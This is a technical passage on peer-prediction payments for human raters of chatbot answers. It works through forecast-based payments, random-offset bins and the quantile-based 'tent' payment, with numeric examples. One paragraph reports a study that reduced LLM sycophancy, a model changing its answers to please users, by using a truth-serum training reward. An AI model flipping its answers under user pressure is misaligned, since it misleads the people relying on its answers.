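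Another version uses a third rater instead of Θ. The penalty applies when the peer's rating is inside the interval and the third rater's is outside, but the first rater's forecast is closer to the third rater's forecast than to the peer's. Honest raters never incur this penalty if raters' forecasts differ more when their impressions differ more, as they do under Gaussian beliefs with a shared prior. This version doesn't require an estimate of the noise, but it does require at least three ratings of each item.

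### Raters with different priors

The version for categories can tolerate some differences between raters' priors. But Radanovic and Faltings prove that on a continuous scale with Gaussian beliefs, no payment based on a rating and a forecast can make honesty strictly best for all raters if their priors may differ.

The proof relies on two raters who form different impressions but make the same forecast of a peer's rating. In the chatbot example, a rater's forecast centres halfway between their prior mean and their own impression. Suppose Ana expects answers to deserve about a 6, but her impression of one answer is an 8. Ben expects about an 8, but his impression of the same answer is a 6. Both forecasts then centre on 7, with the same spread.

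Ana and Ben therefore expect the same payment as each other for any given report. If Ana does strictly better by writing 8, her honest rating, than by writing 6, so does Ben, whose honest rating is 6. No payment rule can make both of them strictly prefer honesty. The requester can't correct Ben's false rating afterwards, because he and Ana would submit identical ratings and forecasts.

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove a related limit for a single rater. If two impressions leave a rater with the same beliefs about other raters' impressions, no payment can make it strictly best to report the two differently, even if the requester knows those beliefs. Similarly, two raters with different priors can have different impressions but make the same forecast. With a few categories, there are gaps between the possible forecasts, so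 a small difference in priors need not cause this overlap. A continuous scale has no gaps, so some difference in impressions can offset any difference in priors.

How much this matters depends on the noise. A difference in impressions cancels out a difference in priors when it is σ²/σ₀² times as large. In the example that ratio is 1, so a two-point difference between Ana's and Ben's impressions can cancel out a two-point difference in their priors. If noise made up a tenth of the variance, the same difference in priors would cancel out a difference of only about 0.2 points in impressions. Clear rating instructions could also help, if they make raters' impressions less noisy.

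Lehmann notes that public data from forecasting studies often show very different priors, and that no study using the Bayesian Truth Serum has reported checking whether its respondents shared a prior. Raters of AI outputs may also use the scale differently from one another.

A requester can get around the impossibility result by asking raters for a forecast both before and after they read the answer. Ana's forecast would rise from 6 to 7 and Ben's would fall from 8 to 7, so the requester could tell that Ana was impressed and Ben was not. Witkowski and Parkes designed a payment of this kind that doesn't require a common prior, but it works only for signals with two values. Asking for both forecasts suits ratings of AI outputs better than opinion polls, because the requester controls when raters first see an answer.

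### The cost of a forecast on every item

In an experiment in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), online workers voted for a top choice or ranked all the options, and some also forecast how others would vote. For a given type of vote, workers took longer per question as the forecast became more complex, but they found all the formats about equally difficult.

Witkowski and Parkes point out that forecasts also get harder as the number of possible ratings grows. A full forecast for a 0 to 10 scale in tenths would need 101 probabilities. If beliefs are Gaussian, a rater can give just a mean and a spread along with the rating, which is a manageable three numbers per item. But a Gaussian is a poor description of ratings that cluster at the top of the scale or around two separate values.

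A larger problem is how precise these numbers must be for the payment to work. Suppose two raters in the chatbot example both write 8, but one forecasts a mean of 7 and the other 7.5. With Θ at 0.042, their forecasts differ by more than the tolerance at every width. An honest rater whose forecasts are always half a point too high would lose about 0.08 per item in penalties, almost as much as a rater who writes 7 instead of 8. The requester could raise Θ to forgive such errors, but then the lies would also go unpenalized. Even careful raters may find it hard to state a belief this exactly, and Hu and Simmons, in *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*, report that people's answers depend on how they are asked.

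Lehmann observes that if raters shared a prior, one rater's forecast would be enough. Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, describe the reports in the 2014 mechanism as "exceedingly complex" and divide the work among three people. In one of their designs, the first person forecasts the second's rating, sees the third's rating and revises the forecast. The third person earns more if their rating makes the revised forecast more accurate. The second and third people never have to forecast. The raters can differ in taste or strictness, and their signals can be continuous, but all three must share a prior about how their ratings are related.

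Forecasts are much easier to collect when the rater is a language model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward to stop a model from changing its answers to please the user. The model answered each true/false question many times, and each time forecast how often it would answer "true". Training cut the share of answers that flipped under pressure from 23% to 4%. Because the "raters" were copies of one model given the same prompt, it was reasonable to assume they shared a prior. The Peer Truth Serum produced a similar improvement without forecasts.

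For human raters, Richardson and Faltings consider the practical cost of forecasts so great that their peer neighbourhood mechanism asks only for the rating.

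## The peer neighbourhood mechanism

Richardson and Faltings presented this mechanism at the AAAI conference in 2024. As with fixed categories, two reports match if they fall in the same bin, but the requester considers many possible positions for the bins and pays the average over all of them. As two reports move apart, fewer positions put them in the same bin, and eventually none do, so the payment falls gradually.

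### From one partition to many

With fixed bins of width 2 and edges at the even numbers, a rater whose impression is 7.3 has no reason to report 7.3 rather than any other score between 6 and 8. Suppose the requester also calculates the payment with edges at the odd numbers, and pays the average of the two amounts. Only scores between 7 and 8 fall in the same bin as 7.3 both times, so the range of equally good reports shrinks from two points to one. Each further set of edges can narrow this range again without narrowing the bins.

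Richardson and Faltings take this to its limit:

1. The requester chooses a partition family, which is a collection of partitions, and gives each partition a probability. On a single scale, the family can be one grid of equal bins, shifted by a random offset.
2. For each partition, the requester adds up the public prior R over each bin to get the bin's prior probability.
3. The requester treats the bins as categories and applies an exact-match payment. With the Peer Truth Serum, a match in bin B pays C / R(B).
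4. The rater receives the average of these payments over the whole family.

The same steps work for any payment that rewards only matches, including output agreement. Richardson and Faltings analyse the Peer Truth Serum version in detail. A requester could also draw one partition and pay according to that, which would pay the same on average, but individual payments would depend more on chance. The requester would have to keep the partition secret until the reports were in, because a rater who knew the bin edges would only need to pick the right bin.

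One of the two requirements for the partition family is that it be point-isolating, meaning that any two different reports that R allows have some chance of falling in different bins. A single fixed partition fails this requirement because reports in the same bin, such as 6.1 and 7.9, always stay together, so a rater could swap one for the other without lowering their score. Shifting the bins by a random offset fixes this. With bins of width 2, even reports 0.01 apart fall in different bins for 0.5% of offsets.

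The family is bin-supported if a report has no chance of landing in a bin with zero prior probability. The Peer Truth Serum divides the payment for a match by that probability, so the payment in such a bin would be infinite.

Richardson and Faltings prove that every public prior has a family with both properties. They start with a randomly shifted grid and merge each empty bin with the nearest nonempty one. Merging avoids infinite payments but removes some incentives. If no past answer has scored below 3, every bin wholly below 3 is empty and gets merged, so no partition separates two scores below 3. A rater who sees an unusually bad answer then earns as much for writing 2.5 as for writing 0.5. The family still counts as point-isolating, because the definition covers only scores that R allows.

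### Payments on a 0 to 10 scale

Suppose R is uniform, C is 1, and the bins have width 2 and a random offset. Away from the ends of the scale, each bin holds 20% of the prior, so a match pays 5. Two reports a distance d apart share a bin unless an edge falls between them, which happens with probability d/2. The average payment is therefore 5 × (1 − d/2), which reaches zero when the reports are two points apart.

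| Two reports | Edges at even numbers only | Average of even and odd edges | Random offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 and 7.4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 7.9 and 8.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6.1 and 7.9 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7.3 and 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a random offset, two raters who report 7.9 and 8.1 earn far more on average than two who report 6.1 and 7.9, whereas fixed bins pay the second pair more. The random offset also removes the permanent bin edges around which raters could adjust their reports. Such adjustment caused the drifting cutoffs that Frongillo and colleagues found.

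A rater's expected payment depends on how reading the answer changed their beliefs. Suppose a rater starts with R as their belief about the peer's report, forms an impression of 7, and moves a tenth of their belief onto exactly 7. The remaining nine tenths stay spread over the scale according to R and contribute 0.9 to the expected payment whatever the rater reports. The tenth at 7 contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if the rater honestly reports 7. It contributes only 0.25 if the rater reports 6 or 8, because either report matches a peer's 7 half the time.

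| Report | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Honest | 1.40 |
| One point off | 1.15 |
| Two or more points off | 0.90 |
| Any report, without having read the answer | 1.00 |

Small lies also reduce the rater's payment. A report that is off by a tenth of a point earns 1.375, a loss of 0.025, or 2.5 cents if each unit is worth a dollar. In the earlier example of Radanovic and Faltings's payment with forecasts, a lie of the same size cost a thousandth of a cent for a penalty of one dollar. However, the two examples assume different beliefs, and the loss here shrinks if the rater is less sure that peers will give exactly the same score.

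These figures also assume that the rater's prior equals R. If the rater instead believes that scores around 3 are over about 56% more common than R implies, writing 3 for every answer pays better than an honest 7, because 0.9 × 1.56 is just over 1.4. If reading an answer moves only a fiftieth of the rater's belief, honesty pays 1.08 and a difference of about 10% is enough. R therefore has to be more accurate when raters learn less from their own impressions about what peers will say.

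### The ends of the scale

Near 0 and 10, the scale cuts some bins short. A short bin has a small prior probability, so a match in it earns more. Two raters who both report 9.9 earn about 15 on average, compared with 5 for two identical reports in the middle of the scale. The average grows without limit as both reports approach 10.

This doesn't tempt a rater who believes what the example assumes, because any report made without reading the answer still has an expected payment of 1. But it makes payments less predictable, and good answers are often rated near the top of a scale.

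The requester could merge any end bin shorter than half a point with its neighbour, which would cap the payment at 20. But no partition would then separate two scores between 9.5 and 10, so raters would have no reason to distinguish a very good answer from a perfect one. Large payments are less of a problem if many past ratings are exactly 10. If a tenth of them are, every bin containing 10 has a prior probability of at least 0.1, and a match in it pays at most 10.

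Raters who coordinate can still exploit the payment. If everyone writes 7 for every answer, each rater earns 5 per item, more than the 1.40 an honest rater expects. If everyone writes 9.9, each earns about 15. Richardson and Faltings prove that honesty is an equilibrium but don't rule out these uninformative equilibria, which the mechanism inherits from the Peer Truth Serum.

### Two conditions on raters' beliefs

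The Peer Truth Serum requires the self-predicting condition for categories. Richardson and Faltings extend this condition to a family of partitions in two ways. In the formulas below, x is the rater's impression, y is any other report, θ is a partition drawn from the family, and Bθ(x) is the bin of θ that contains x. Pr(B | x) is the rater's probability that a peer's report falls in bin B.

The Partition-Invariant condition requires the self-predicting condition to hold for almost every partition, meaning with probability 1:

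Pr(Bθ(x) | x) / R(Bθ(x)) > Pr(B | x) / R(B), for every other bin B of the partition θ.

The Partition-Expected condition requires it only on average over the family, where E stands for that average:

E[Pr(Bθ(x) | x) / R(Bθ(x))] > E[Pr(Bθ(y) | x) / R(Bθ(y))], for every y other than x.

Either condition makes the payment incentive compatible for a rater whose prior is R. Under a single partition, a rater who reports y and believes their peers are honest expects a payment of C × Pr(Bθ(y) | x) / R(Bθ(y)). Averaging over partitions gives C times the right-hand side of the Partition-Expected condition. For an honest report, the average is C times the left-hand side, so the condition implies that honest reporting maximizes the rater's expected payment.

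The Partition-Invariant condition implies the Partition-Expected one. Under any single partition, the reports x and y earn the same if they share a bin, and the Partition-Invariant condition guarantees that x earns more if an edge separates them. Because the family is point-isolating, such an edge has a positive probability, so x earns strictly more on average.

When a rater's prior equals R, the Partition-Expected condition holds exactly when honesty is strictly best, so it is little more than a restatement of the desired result. The proof doesn't show whether people's beliefs meet the condition, so the case for the mechanism depends on which ways of updating beliefs satisfy it.

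The definition of the condition does not limit how widely a rater can spread their added belief. In the example with a uniform prior, and away from the ends, they can spread it as widely as they like, provided it is symmetric around a single peak at their impression. Richardson later wrote in his thesis that the condition seems stronger than necessary because it limits this spread, but the limit appears to come from the method of proof, which considers only beliefs narrow enough for a local maximum in the payment to be the overall maximum.

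### Adding belief at a single point

Richardson and Faltings concentrate on additive updates, in which the rater mixes their prior with a new distribution K, called the update kernel:

posterior = (1 − α) × prior + α × K.

The weight α measures how far one observation moves the rater's belief. An α of 0.1 treats the prior as worth nine earlier observations. A second observation would then get a weight of 1/11, a third 1/12, and so on, so that all observations end up counting equally and their order doesn't matter.

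Richardson and Faltings also ask whether a rater who kept updating this way on independent samples would eventually learn the true distribution of reports. This is a test of whether a way of updating is sensible rather than a description of what raters do, since people normally rate an answer only once.

The simplest kernel puts all its weight on the rater's own observation, as in the example with an impression of 7. Richardson and Faltings call this the Empirical Update. After many samples, the rater's belief is close to a plain tally of what they have seen, and that tally converges to the true distribution.

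This update meets the Partition-Invariant condition for any public prior and any family with the two required properties. In every partition, the posterior-to-prior ratio is (1 − α) + α / R(B) for the bin containing the observation and 1 − α for every other bin, so the observation's bin always has the highest ratio. The rater doesn't need to know the bins' widths or edges.

Taken literally, though, the update is odd on a fine scale. A rater who thinks an answer deserves 8.1 would have to believe that peers are more likely to say 8.1 but no more likely to say 8.0 or 8.2. Richardson and Faltings accept that a rater who doubts the precision of their observation may prefer to spread the added probability over nearby values.

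### Spreading the added belief

Suppose the rater's impression is 6 and the kernel is a triangle that peaks at 6 and falls to zero at 5 and 7. With a uniform prior, bins of width 2 and an α of 0.1, honest reporting still earns the most, about 1.32. But a report that is off by a tenth of a point now reduces the payment by only about 0.0024, or a quarter of a cent if each unit is worth a dollar. The loss was ten times as large when the added belief was concentrated at a single point.

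With an uneven prior, a symmetric kernel may no longer make honesty best. Imagine moving a report slightly upwards. In most partitions it stays in the same bin, but in a few it crosses an edge, leaving the bin just below it for the one just above. At the best report, those two bins must pay equally:

K(bin just below) / R(bin just below) = K(bin just above) / R(bin just above).

Honest reporting is therefore the rater's best strategy only if they split the added belief between the two sides of their impression in the same ratio as R's probabilities for the two bins. That ratio depends on how wide the bins are.

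For example, suppose high scores are more common than low ones, and R rises linearly from zero at a score of 0 to its highest value at 10. The table shows how a rater with an impression of 6 would have to split the added belief. The last column shows the best report for a rater who instead uses the symmetric triangle from 5 to 7.

| Bin width | Prior probability just below 6 | Prior probability just above 6 | Share of added belief that must lie below 6 | Best report with a symmetric triangle |
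|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 46% | 5.96 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 42% | 5.91 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 33% | 5.81 |

The rater has read the same answer in every row, but the belief that makes honest reporting the best strategy changes with the requester's choice of bins. Richardson calls this a fault of the framework and sees no reason why raters' beliefs should follow the requester's bins. The thesis then proposes a different payment, which uses the public prior to measure how far apart two reports are.

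Shading of this size would hardly matter for a reward model, because an error of 0.09 is small compared with ordinary disagreement between raters. The error shrinks as the added belief becomes more concentrated. With bins of width 2 and a triangle from 5.8 to 6.2, it would be about 0.02. Larger errors are possible if the added belief peaks somewhere other than the rater's own impression. Some sensible updates are also not additive. For example, a rater who treats each impression as a noisy view of an answer's true quality reshapes the whole distribution.

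### Rating two qualities at once

The mechanism also works when a report consists of several numbers, such as one score for accuracy and another for tone. With two scores, a report is a point on a plane and the bins are rectangles, which the requester shifts at random along both axes. Two reports match if they fall in the same rectangle.

Richardson and Faltings prove that with two or more scores, a rater who spreads the added belief smoothly over nearby values cannot in general both meet the Partition-Invariant condition and converge to the truth after many observations.

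To see the conflict, suppose a rater gives 6 for accuracy and 5 for tone, and consider partitions with an edge at an accuracy of exactly 6. Depending on the partition, the two bins that meet at that edge might cover tone from 3.5 to 5.5 or from 4.5 to 6.5. Suppose R puts two thirds of the two bins' probability on the less accurate side in the first case, but only one third in the second. To meet the condition, the rater's added belief would have to be split two to one between the less and more accurate bins in the first case, and one to two in the second.

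Belief concentrated tightly around the rater's two scores can't meet both requirements, because all of it lies inside the two bins in either case, so the split stays the same. The rater could meet both only by spreading the added belief far enough for the bins to cut off different parts of it. But if the added belief must always stay that spread out, the rater can never learn a true distribution that is more concentrated.

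The Partition-Expected condition requires balance only on average over all bin positions. If the two ranges of tone were equally likely and their pairs of bins held equal prior probability, an even split would be enough. Payments would favour a lower accuracy score in some partitions and a higher one in others, and these incentives would cancel out.

Richardson and Faltings use this freedom to construct a kernel that meets the Partition-Expected condition for any public prior. The kernel is a triangle for one score and a pyramid for several, with its peak at the observation. Its base can be arbitrarily narrow but may be off-centre from the peak. As the base slides from one extreme to the other, the imbalance between the two sides changes from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between. With several scores, the Poincaré–Miranda theorem guarantees a position that balances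 every direction at once, and gradient descent can find it.

In the earlier example with a rising prior and bins of width 2, a suitable triangle with a base two points wide would run from about 5.17 to 7.17 and peak at 6. With bins of width 4, it would run from about 5.33 to 7.33. Because the base can shrink with each observation, a rater using these kernels would eventually learn the true distribution.

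The proof shows that suitable smooth beliefs always exist, but it doesn't show that raters actually hold them. To choose the right pyramid, a rater would need to know the public prior and the bin size, and then calculate where the pyramid's base should go. A requester can more reasonably expect raters to add belief roughly symmetrically around their own scores. With such beliefs, honest reporting is only approximately the best strategy when the prior is uneven.

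### The simulations

Richardson and Faltings tested the mechanism on artificial data, not with human raters. For each simulation, they drew five random values between 0 and 1. They gave each value one random weight for the true distribution and another for the public prior, so the two distributions contained the same values with different probabilities. In a second version, they replaced each value with a bell curve centred on it. They also ran both versions in two dimensions.

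The simulated raters gave the new observation half the weight in their updated beliefs. They used the point-mass update for the separate values and pyramid kernels for the bell curves. In one dimension, the bins were 0.2 wide. Richardson and Faltings moved each report away from the true observation in steps of one thirtieth and calculated the payment at every step. They did this first with the rater's own belief about peers and then with 200 honest peer reports.

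The simulated raters always expected honest reports to earn them the most. This confirms the calculations but isn't evidence about how real raters behave, since the simulated raters updated their beliefs exactly as the proofs require.

Honest reports did not always earn the most when scored against the actual peer reports, because the public prior R was wrong about how common some values were. Suppose two values each have a true weight of 0.2, but R gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.1. If the values are too far apart to share a bin, a rater who observes the first expects to earn 1.75 for reporting it and 0.5 for reporting the second. The honest report actually earns 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 on average, and the false one earns 0.2/0.1 = 2.

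Richardson and Faltings argue that this doesn't affect incentives, because raters choose their reports based on what they believe at the time. That is reasonable for a single report, but someone who rates hundreds of chatbot answers and sees the payments may notice which scores pay well, and then has a reason to give them more often. A requester could reduce the problem by updating R during the job or by holding back payment details until the end.

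### Choosing the width of the bins

Richardson and Faltings also varied the bin width from one thirtieth to 1 and found that narrower bins made payments more variable. Averaging over offsets therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between precision and steady pay that fixed bins have.

The table below shows the trade-off on a 0 to 10 scale with a uniform prior. The honest rater's belief about peers is correct, and it places a tenth of its probability on a triangular distribution that extends one point on either side of the rater's impression. The totals are for 100 independent items, are shown with one standard deviation, and ignore the ends of the scale.

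| Bin width | Largest payment per item | Honest rater's total | Total without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 132 ± 17 | 100 ± 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 157 ± 29 | 100 ± 24 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 173 ± 45 | 100 ± 35 |

Paying the average over all offsets somewhat reduces the honest rater's standard deviation. With bins of width 2, it is 17, compared with 22 if the requester drew a single offset for each item.

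Narrower bins increase the average reward for reading, but they also increase the effect of luck. Of these three widths, a width of 1 separates the honest rater from the careless one most reliably, though not by much. Even at that width, a careless rater would earn more than an honest one on about 7% of jobs of this length.

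## The Continuous Truth Serum, which measures distance by past ratings

The second half of Richardson's thesis rebuilds the neighbourhood mechanism so that raters' beliefs no longer have to follow the requester's bins. The new payment, the Continuous Truth Serum, depends on how many past ratings lie between two ratings, not on how many points separate them.

One of the two faults Richardson wants to remove is this dependence on the bins. The theory would even let a requester put scores near 2 and scores near 9 in the same bin, and raters would then have to consider both ranges more likely after seeing a single answer.

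The other fault is that a match in a bin with no past ratings earns an infinite payment. The neighbourhood mechanism avoids this only by forbidding empty bins, which Richardson describes as an artificial fix.

### From scores to quantiles

The fix starts by replacing each rating with its quantile, the share of past ratings at or below it. If 60% of past ratings are 8 or lower, a rating of 8 has a quantile of 0.60. The requester then uses bins that each hold the same share, b, of past ratings, even if some bins span more points than others.

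Such bins can't simply slide along the scale. With five bins of 20% each, the lowest must cover the bottom fifth of past ratings, the next must cover the second fifth, and so on. Moving the edges up would leave a bin with less than 20% at the bottom. Richardson first gets around this by joining the top of the scale to the bottom, so that the bins can rotate as if on a circle. But the payment depends only on whether two reports share a bin, so the requester needs only the bin around the rater's report and can leave the rest of the scale undivided. The calculation is then short:

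1. The requester converts the rater's report and the peer's report to quantiles, q and q'.
2. An interval of length b, placed at random around q, also contains q' with probability 1 − |q − q'|/b, or never if the two are more than b apart.
3. The interval holds a share b of past ratings, so a match in it pays 1/b under the Peer Truth Serum.

Multiplying the probability by the payment gives the average over all positions, which Richardson calls the tent function after its shape:

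T(q, q') = max(0, (b − |q − q'|) / b²).

The payment is 1/b when the quantiles are equal and falls linearly to zero as the gap between them grows to b. The area under this triangle is 1 for every b.

When a report is near either end of the scale, part of its tent extends past quantile 0 or 1, where there are no peers. Such reports would earn less on average, so raters would have a reason to shift their reports toward the middle. The requester therefore adds the missing area to the payment as a fixed amount. With b = 0.2, this amount is 0.28 for a report at quantile 0.95 and 0.5 for a report at the very end.

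If all scores on a 0 to 10 scale are equally common in past ratings, the tent with b = 0.2 pays the same as the neighbourhood mechanism with bins of width 2, except near the ends of the scale. As two reports approach 10, the neighbourhood payment grows without limit, but the tent payment never exceeds 5.5.

### Where past ratings crowd together

The two payments differ when some scores are more common than others. Suppose 22% of past ratings are at most 5, 25% at most 6, 40% at most 7, 60% at most 8 and 72% at most 8.5. The table uses b = 0.2.

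| Two reports | Quantiles | Tent payment | Chance of sharing a bin two points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.22 and 0.25 | 4.25 | 50% |
| 8 and 8.5 | 0.60 and 0.72 | 2.00 | 75% |
| 5 and 7 | 0.22 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 0% |

Two raters who report 5 and 6 earn more than twice as much as two who report 8 and 8.5, although 5 and 6 are twice as far apart in points. Only 3% of past ratings lie between 5 and 6, compared with 12% between 8 and 8.5, so two raters who both report in the 5 to 6 range agree on an unusual rating.

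Scores for AI outputs may well bunch near the top like this, and the tent then gives raters the strongest reason to be precise there. A rater who moves a tenth of their belief onto exactly their own score expects 1.40 for honesty, as in the earlier example. This rater expects 0.30 less for writing 8.5 instead of 8, but only 0.075 less for writing 6 instead of 5. That suits a reward model that has to pick the best of several good answers much better than one that has to tell mediocre answers from bad ones.

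The extra precision can also reduce what honest raters earn. If they commonly differ by half a point, two who write 8 and 8.5 earn 2 instead of 5, even though neither was careless. A requester can reduce this loss by increasing b, but the payment then gives raters less reward for reading.

### Which beliefs make honesty best

Richardson proves that honesty is strictly best if a rater starts from the public prior and then adds belief in a way that meets three conditions:

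- Bounded: all the added belief fits inside one interval that contains the rater's own observation and holds a share b of past ratings.
- Balanced: the rater adds as much belief above the observation as below it. If some of the added belief is on exactly the observed score, the two sides may differ by up to that amount.
- Concentrated: the added belief doesn't vanish at the observation itself. This rules out a rater who would give an answer 8 and now expects more 7s and 9s from peers, but no more 8s.

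The Partition-Expected condition required raters to divide their added belief among equal-width bins in proportion to the public prior. When the bins have equal probability instead, the split is always one to one, so a rater can spread belief symmetrically around their own score without calculating anything from R.

In the earlier example with a rising prior, a rater with an impression of 6 and a symmetric triangle from 5 to 7 did best by reporting slightly less than 6. Under the tent function with b = 0.3, the best report is exactly 6.

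The best report is also exactly 6 with b = 0.2, although 24% of the prior lies between 5 and 7, so the added belief is too wide to count as bounded. Richardson accepts that the bounded condition is sufficient but not necessary. This matters where ratings crowd together. In the table's example, a rater who would give an 8 meets the condition with a symmetric belief only if it stays within about 0.4 points on either side, which is hard for someone judging an essay to do. But if this rater spreads the added belief over two points on each side, the best report is still about 7.95.

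Richardson's proof that symmetric beliefs qualify does not account for a small effect near the ends of the scale. The fixed amount added there is slightly too large for a rater who has moved some belief away from the prior, so the best report is slightly nearer the end of the scale than the honest one. In the example, a rater with an impression of about 9.5 would gain by reporting roughly 0.03 points higher, a negligible difference.

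### Categories and unseen ratings

The same payment works for categories. A category with a prior probability of 0.1 takes up a tenth of the quantile range. The requester places the rater's report in the middle of its category's stretch and averages the tent over the whole stretch for the peer's category. If b is at most half the probability of the rarest category, the tent stays inside the rater's category. A match then pays 1/R(r), as under the Peer Truth Serum, and reports that don't match earn nothing. In the safety example, where "unsafe" has a prior probability of 0.1, a match on "unsafe" again pays 10.

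This causes a problem for ordinary rating scales. Past ratings in steps of a tenth form 101 separate categories. Richardson's proof requires b to be less than half the probability of the rarest category, and at that setting a report of 7.3 paired with a report of 7.4 earns nothing. To reward closeness, the requester has to smooth the past ratings into a continuous curve or choose a larger b and give up the proof's guarantee. A spike of perfect scores causes a similar problem. If 10% of past ratings are exactly 10 and the requester smooths only the rest, b must be below 0.05, and payments for other scores can then exceed 20.

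The tent replaces an infinite payment with a finite one for unseen categories. Suppose past grades are 20% ones, 30% twos, no threes, 30% fours and 20% fives, and b is 0.1. A three has a quantile of 0.5, on the border between the twos and the fours. Two raters who both write 3 earn 10. A rater who writes 3 when the peer writes 2 or 4 earns 1.67, half of what two matching twos or fours would earn. But this partial credit makes sense only if the categories have a natural order. For unordered labels, such as types of error, which ones count as neighbours would depend on how the requester arranged them. Richardson suggests arranging such categories in more than one dimension but doesn't develop the idea.

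Faltings and colleagues' simpler remedy for the Peer Truth Serum was to start the tally with a small count, such as 1, in every category. This keeps payments finite, but a match on a category with one count in a thousand still pays 1,000. The requester must also know in advance that the category exists.

On a numeric scale, the tent removes the infinite payment but doesn't restore the missing incentive. If no past answer scored below 3, every score below 3 has a quantile of 0. Two raters who write 0.5 and 2.5 each earn the maximum of 5.5 when b is 0.2, so neither has a reason to be more exact. Combining the tent with small starting counts across the whole scale helps a little, because the quantiles of 0.5 and 2.5 would then differ slightly and the tent would still cap the payment. But if only 1% of the adjusted prior lies between the two scores, confusing them lowers the payment to the rater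 in the earlier example by just 0.03.

### Paying for effort

A rater who hasn't read the answer has only the public prior to predict the peer's report. Under that prior, the peer's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected payment is therefore the area under the tent plus the correction, and this sum is 1 for every report. Faltings and colleagues call such a payment arbitrage-free. They show that honesty remains best for raters who learn very little from an item only if the payment has this property, since even a small advantage for one report would outweigh what those raters had learned.

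Once the requester subtracts 1 from every payment, as with the Peer Truth Serum, the rater who expects 1.40 for honesty averages 0.40 for reading the answer and 0 for skipping it. If careful reading takes 50 cents' worth of the rater's time, each unit of payment must be worth more than $1.25. Raters don't know what they will see before they read, so their expected gain is the average over all the scores they might give.

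The same rater's gain is 0.90 with b = 0.1 and only 0.10 with b = 0.5, so a requester who widens the tent to steady the payments also has to pay more per unit.

### Simulated raters and fixed bins

Richardson tested the payment on artificial data. In most runs, the public prior was a smoothed curve through only ten samples from the true distribution. The simulated raters gave their own observation a tenth of the weight in their updated beliefs and spread that weight in a symmetric triangle around the observation. Honest reports always had the highest expected payment under the raters' own beliefs, as the proofs guarantee.

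Actual payments were less consistent. When Richardson varied b from 0.1 to 0.5, the honest report in one run had a negative average payment at the narrower settings, after subtracting 1, because fewer peers gave scores near that report than the public prior predicted. A requester with few past ratings could therefore underpay careful raters because of which answers they were given to rate.

Richardson also compared the tent with the Peer Truth Serum on fixed bins, and payments varied by similar amounts under both. The tent's advantage is that its width b doesn't limit how precise an honest report can be, whereas the width of a fixed bin does. The width b still determines how local a rater's added belief should be and how much payments vary.

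Richardson notes that the spread of payments was about as large as the payments and suggests comparing each report with several peers. In the example with b = 0.2, the honest rater's gain of 0.40 comes with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the gain would take about 22 independent peers for each answer. Few requesters would pay for that many, so raters would have to rely on the random variation in payments averaging out over a long job.

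### One scale and one shared prior

Quantiles require answers that can be ordered from lowest to highest, so they don't work for written critiques. Richardson develops the theory only for a single scale. When raters score both accuracy and tone, there is no single ranking of the pairs of scores. A requester could pay for each score separately, but the neighbourhood mechanism handles both at once.

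The proof also assumes that every rater's prior equals R. An outdated R causes two problems, because the requester uses it both to set the reward for a match and to measure distance. Suppose 10% of past ratings were between 9 and 10, but the AI system has improved and raters know that 30% of answers now score that high. A rater thinks one answer deserves a middling score and, as before, moves a tenth of their belief onto that score. With b = 0.2, reporting that score has an expected payment of about 1.20, while reporting 9.5 has one of about 1.66. The 30% of answers that now score between 9 and 10 also share only a tenth of the quantile range, so raters have less reason to distinguish among them than they would with an up-to-date prior.

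Raters who coordinate still earn far more than honest ones, but they no longer get a large bonus for agreeing on a rare score. Even a group that always writes 10 earns at most 5.5 per item, before the requester subtracts anything.

Richardson reports no test with human raters. The calculations show that people with suitable beliefs should be honest, but not whether raters would understand a payment based on quantiles, or whether seeing an answer changes their expectations about peers as the theory requires.

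## A rater who believes each answer has a true quality seen with noise

The proofs for the peer neighbourhood mechanism and the Continuous Truth Serum mainly cover raters who start from the public prior and give more probability to scores near their own. When a question has a right answer, many people would instead assume that the answer they are rating has a true quality, that every rater sees it imperfectly, and that an unusually high impression is probably a little too high.

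Suppose ratings on a 0 to 10 scale have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Each rating is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 2. True quality is the same for all raters and accounts for half of the variance, so the correlation between two raters' impressions is 0.5, as in the high/low example of Frongillo and colleagues. Everyone knows these figures, and the public prior R is accurate. One rater reads an answer and forms an impression of 7.

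### What the rater expects from a peer

The rater's forecast of the peer's report centres on 6, halfway between the mean and their own impression, as in the earlier examples where noise makes up half the variance. The forecast's variance is 3, of which 1 comes from the rater's remaining doubt about quality and 2 from the peer's error. For an impression x and a correlation ρ, the forecast centres on 5 + ρ(x − 5).

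In this forecast, a peer score near 0 is 93% less likely than under the prior, one near 3 is 58% less likely, and one near 5 is only 2% less likely. Only adding belief near 7 to the prior would instead make all scores far from 7 less likely by the same percentage.

### The best report under each payment

Suppose first that the payment depends only on how close the two reports are. The rater's forecast of the other report is symmetric with a single peak at 6, so the rater does best to report 6, which is closer to the mean than their honest report of 7.

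Under the Peer Truth Serum with very small bins, the expected payment for a report r is proportional to the forecast's density at r divided by the prior's. The logarithm of this ratio is

constant − (r − 6)²/6 + (r − 5)²/8.

It peaks where (r − 6)/3 = (r − 5)/4, which gives r = 9. In general, the best report is 5 + (x − 5)/ρ, so the rater exaggerates.

This is because, by Bayes' rule, the same ratio measures how much more likely the rater's own 7 would be if the peer had seen r. A peer who saw 7 would expect the rater to see about 6, while a peer who saw 9 would expect 7. The rater's 7 is therefore most likely if the peer saw 9. With C set to 1, the expected payment is 1.61 for reporting 7 and 1.90 for reporting 9.

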